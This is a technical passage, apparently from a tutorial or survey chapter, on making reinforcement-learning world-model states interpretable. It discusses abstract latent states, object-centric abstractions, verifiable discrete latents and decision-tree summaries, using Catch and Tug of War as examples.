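Researchers can write down 68 quantities by hand for a game they designed themselves. Many groups have tried to give learned states some of the same advantages. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers on explaining agents, 49 of which make some part of the decision process readable to people. Of these, 33 build in the readable part from the start, and the other 16 use it to replace a state space that was hard to read. The survey only includes papers up to 2024, so it misses recent designs such as the 2026 model by Tamassia and colleagues,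 which predicts a few named quantities alongside DreamerV3's latent state.

One approach is to make the latent state so small that a person can plot it. *Combined Reinforcement Learning via Abstract Representations* (François-Lavet et al., 2019) trains an encoder together with a dynamics model, a reward model and a value function. The dynamics model predicts the change τ(x, a) that action a makes to the abstract state x. A further loss pushes randomly chosen states apart to prevent the encoder from collapsing.

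In a small maze without rewards, the agent learned a two-number latent state from 5,000 random steps. This state reproduced the layout of the maze, whereas a t-SNE map of the screens did not, because t-SNE compares images without using information about which position leads to which. In a game much like Catch, with a falling block and a paddle, the agent learned a state of three numbers, as many as the game needs, and eventually caught every block.

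An optional loss gives the axes a direction:

L = −cos( τ(x, a), v(a) ).

The designer chooses v(a), the direction in which action a should move the first few numbers of the latent state. The cosine between v(a) and the predicted change in those numbers is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the maze, setting v = (1, 0) for one action made the first number increase whenever the agent took that action.

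This training makes the axis easier to read but does not determine exactly what the axis measures. In Catch, suppose a designer requires only that the first number rise after "right" and fall after "left". The paddle's column meets this requirement, but so does the paddle's column plus half the ball's column, because the ball moves one column per step and so changes the sum by only half as much as the paddle does. Anyone who read this sum as the paddle's position would be mistaken, and a rule that the paddle moves at most one column per step would report false violations. A probe would still be needed to find out what the number contains.

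### States made of objects

GX-Chen, Marino and Fergus (2025), in *Efficient Exploration and Discriminative World Model Learning with an Object-Centric Abstraction*, describe an abstract state as a set of items, each with an attribute, such as a potion that is "in the inventory". An abstract action specifies an item and the attribute it should get. The model predicts only the probability q that the attempt succeeds. If it succeeds, only that item's attribute changes; otherwise the state stays the same.

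This suits the earlier game with the key and the door. With the key on the floor, a trained model might give "key: in the inventory" a probability of 0.99 and "door: open" a probability of 0.01. With the key in the inventory, "door: open" might rise to 0.98. A person can read these numbers as a list of what is possible. The planner assigns each step a length of −log q, where q is the step's probability, so the shortest route is the one most likely to succeed. Fetching the key and then opening the door succeeds with probability 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 0.97.

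The form of the model rules out some of the errors from Tug of War. A prediction can change only the attribute that the action names, so other items cannot appear or change by accident. The remaining check is whether each probability is right. The same restriction prevents the model from representing an action with two effects. GX-Chen and colleagues report that replanning after each step handles such cases in practice.

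GX-Chen and colleagues tested the design on crafting games and on MiniHack, a set of dungeon tasks in which useful events are rare. It needed about a tenth as much play as DreamerV3 did with the same abstraction. In MiniHack, every agent that used the abstraction also learned more efficiently than the agents that used the ordinary observations and actions. In these main experiments, however, the agents were given the mapping from observations to items and the low-level skills for changing attributes. They also show that an agent can learn the skills if it has the mapping, and can learn the mapping if it has labelled examples. They leave discovering the items without labels for later work. Someone therefore still has to decide which items and attributes count, as the designers of Tug of War did, and the model cannot represent a relevant object missing from the list.

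### Discrete states that a program can verify

A person does not need to read every state if a program can check them all. The discrete latent models of Delgrange and colleagues use 9 to 16 bits per state, which gives between 512 and 65,536 states, few enough for existing verification tools. The designer lists properties of interest, such as whether the agent has failed, and the encoder copies each one into its own bit. The tools can then compute how likely the agent is to fail in the latent model, even though most bits have no assigned meaning.

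The result applies to the real game only as far as the model matches it. Delgrange and colleagues estimate the mismatch from recorded play, as the average of

1 − P(the latent state that came next),

where P is the probability that the model gave to that state. With the precision they chose, an error of at most 0.01 with 99.5% confidence, the formula requires about 33,400 steps. On five small control tasks, including CartPole and Lunar Lander, the simplified policies eventually did as well as the originals, and the estimated mismatch was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6.

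These values are too high for a useful guarantee at the usual discount factors. The average error in the discounted probability of reaching a failure is at most γL/(1 − γ), where L is the mismatch. With γ = 0.9 and L = 0.2, this bound is 1.8, but two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. At L = 0.2, the bound is uninformative for any γ above about 0.83. The true mismatch may be much smaller, because the estimate includes ordinary randomness as well as model error. For example, if a fair coin decides the next state, a perfect model gives each outcome a probability of 0.5 and still has an estimated mismatch of 0.5.

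*Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris, 2024) provides a guarantee for continuous abstract states. The agent plans with skills that last many steps, such as moving to another part of a maze. The abstract state must contain enough information to predict whether each skill can start and where it will end. The paper proves that simulated plans match real ones exactly when this condition holds, and that the loss in value is limited when it holds approximately. The condition does not involve the reward, so the model can serve several tasks. It also does not determine what the individual numbers in the state mean, so a person would still need a probe or a decoder to interpret them.

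### Regions of a decision tree

*TripleTree* (Bewley and Lawry, 2021) starts with quantities that a person already understands and groups their values into regions. It observes an agent from outside and grows a decision tree, a series of questions such as "is the speed below 0.05?". For each final region, the tree stores the agent's typical action, the average value, the average change of the state in one step, and the probability of moving to each other region.

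To choose the next question, the method compares how much each candidate would reduce the variation within regions:

Q = θ₁Q_A/I_A + θ₂Q_V/I_V + θ₃Q_D/I_D.

Q_A, Q_V and Q_D are the reductions in the variation of actions, values and changes of state. Each I is the variation before any splitting and is used to put the three reductions on the same scale. The weights θ determine which reduction matters most. Putting all the weight on actions gives a summary of the policy, and putting it all on changes of state gives a summary of the dynamics.

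Bewley and Lawry first tested this on a car driving along a straight road, whose state is just its position and speed. With up to 200 regions and equal weight on actions, changes of state and values, the tree predicted actions and changes of state almost as well as trees grown to predict only one of them. It was noticeably worse at predicting values, because value often varied within regions where the action and movement stayed the same.

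Each question concerns only one quantity, which can make simple behaviour look complicated. In Catch, the right move depends on the difference between the landing column and the paddle's column. If the two columns are plotted against each other, a diagonal line separates "left" from "right", and the tree can only approximate that line with many small rectangles arranged like a staircase. A designer could solve the problem by adding the difference as a separate quantity, but would have to think of it first.

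The regions also describe what happened in the game, not what a planner predicted. A tree grown from recorded games of Tug of War would never contain a base that gains health, even if the agent's model often predicted one. A researcher could find such errors by sorting the planner's predicted states into the same regions and comparing the predicted moves between regions with the real ones.
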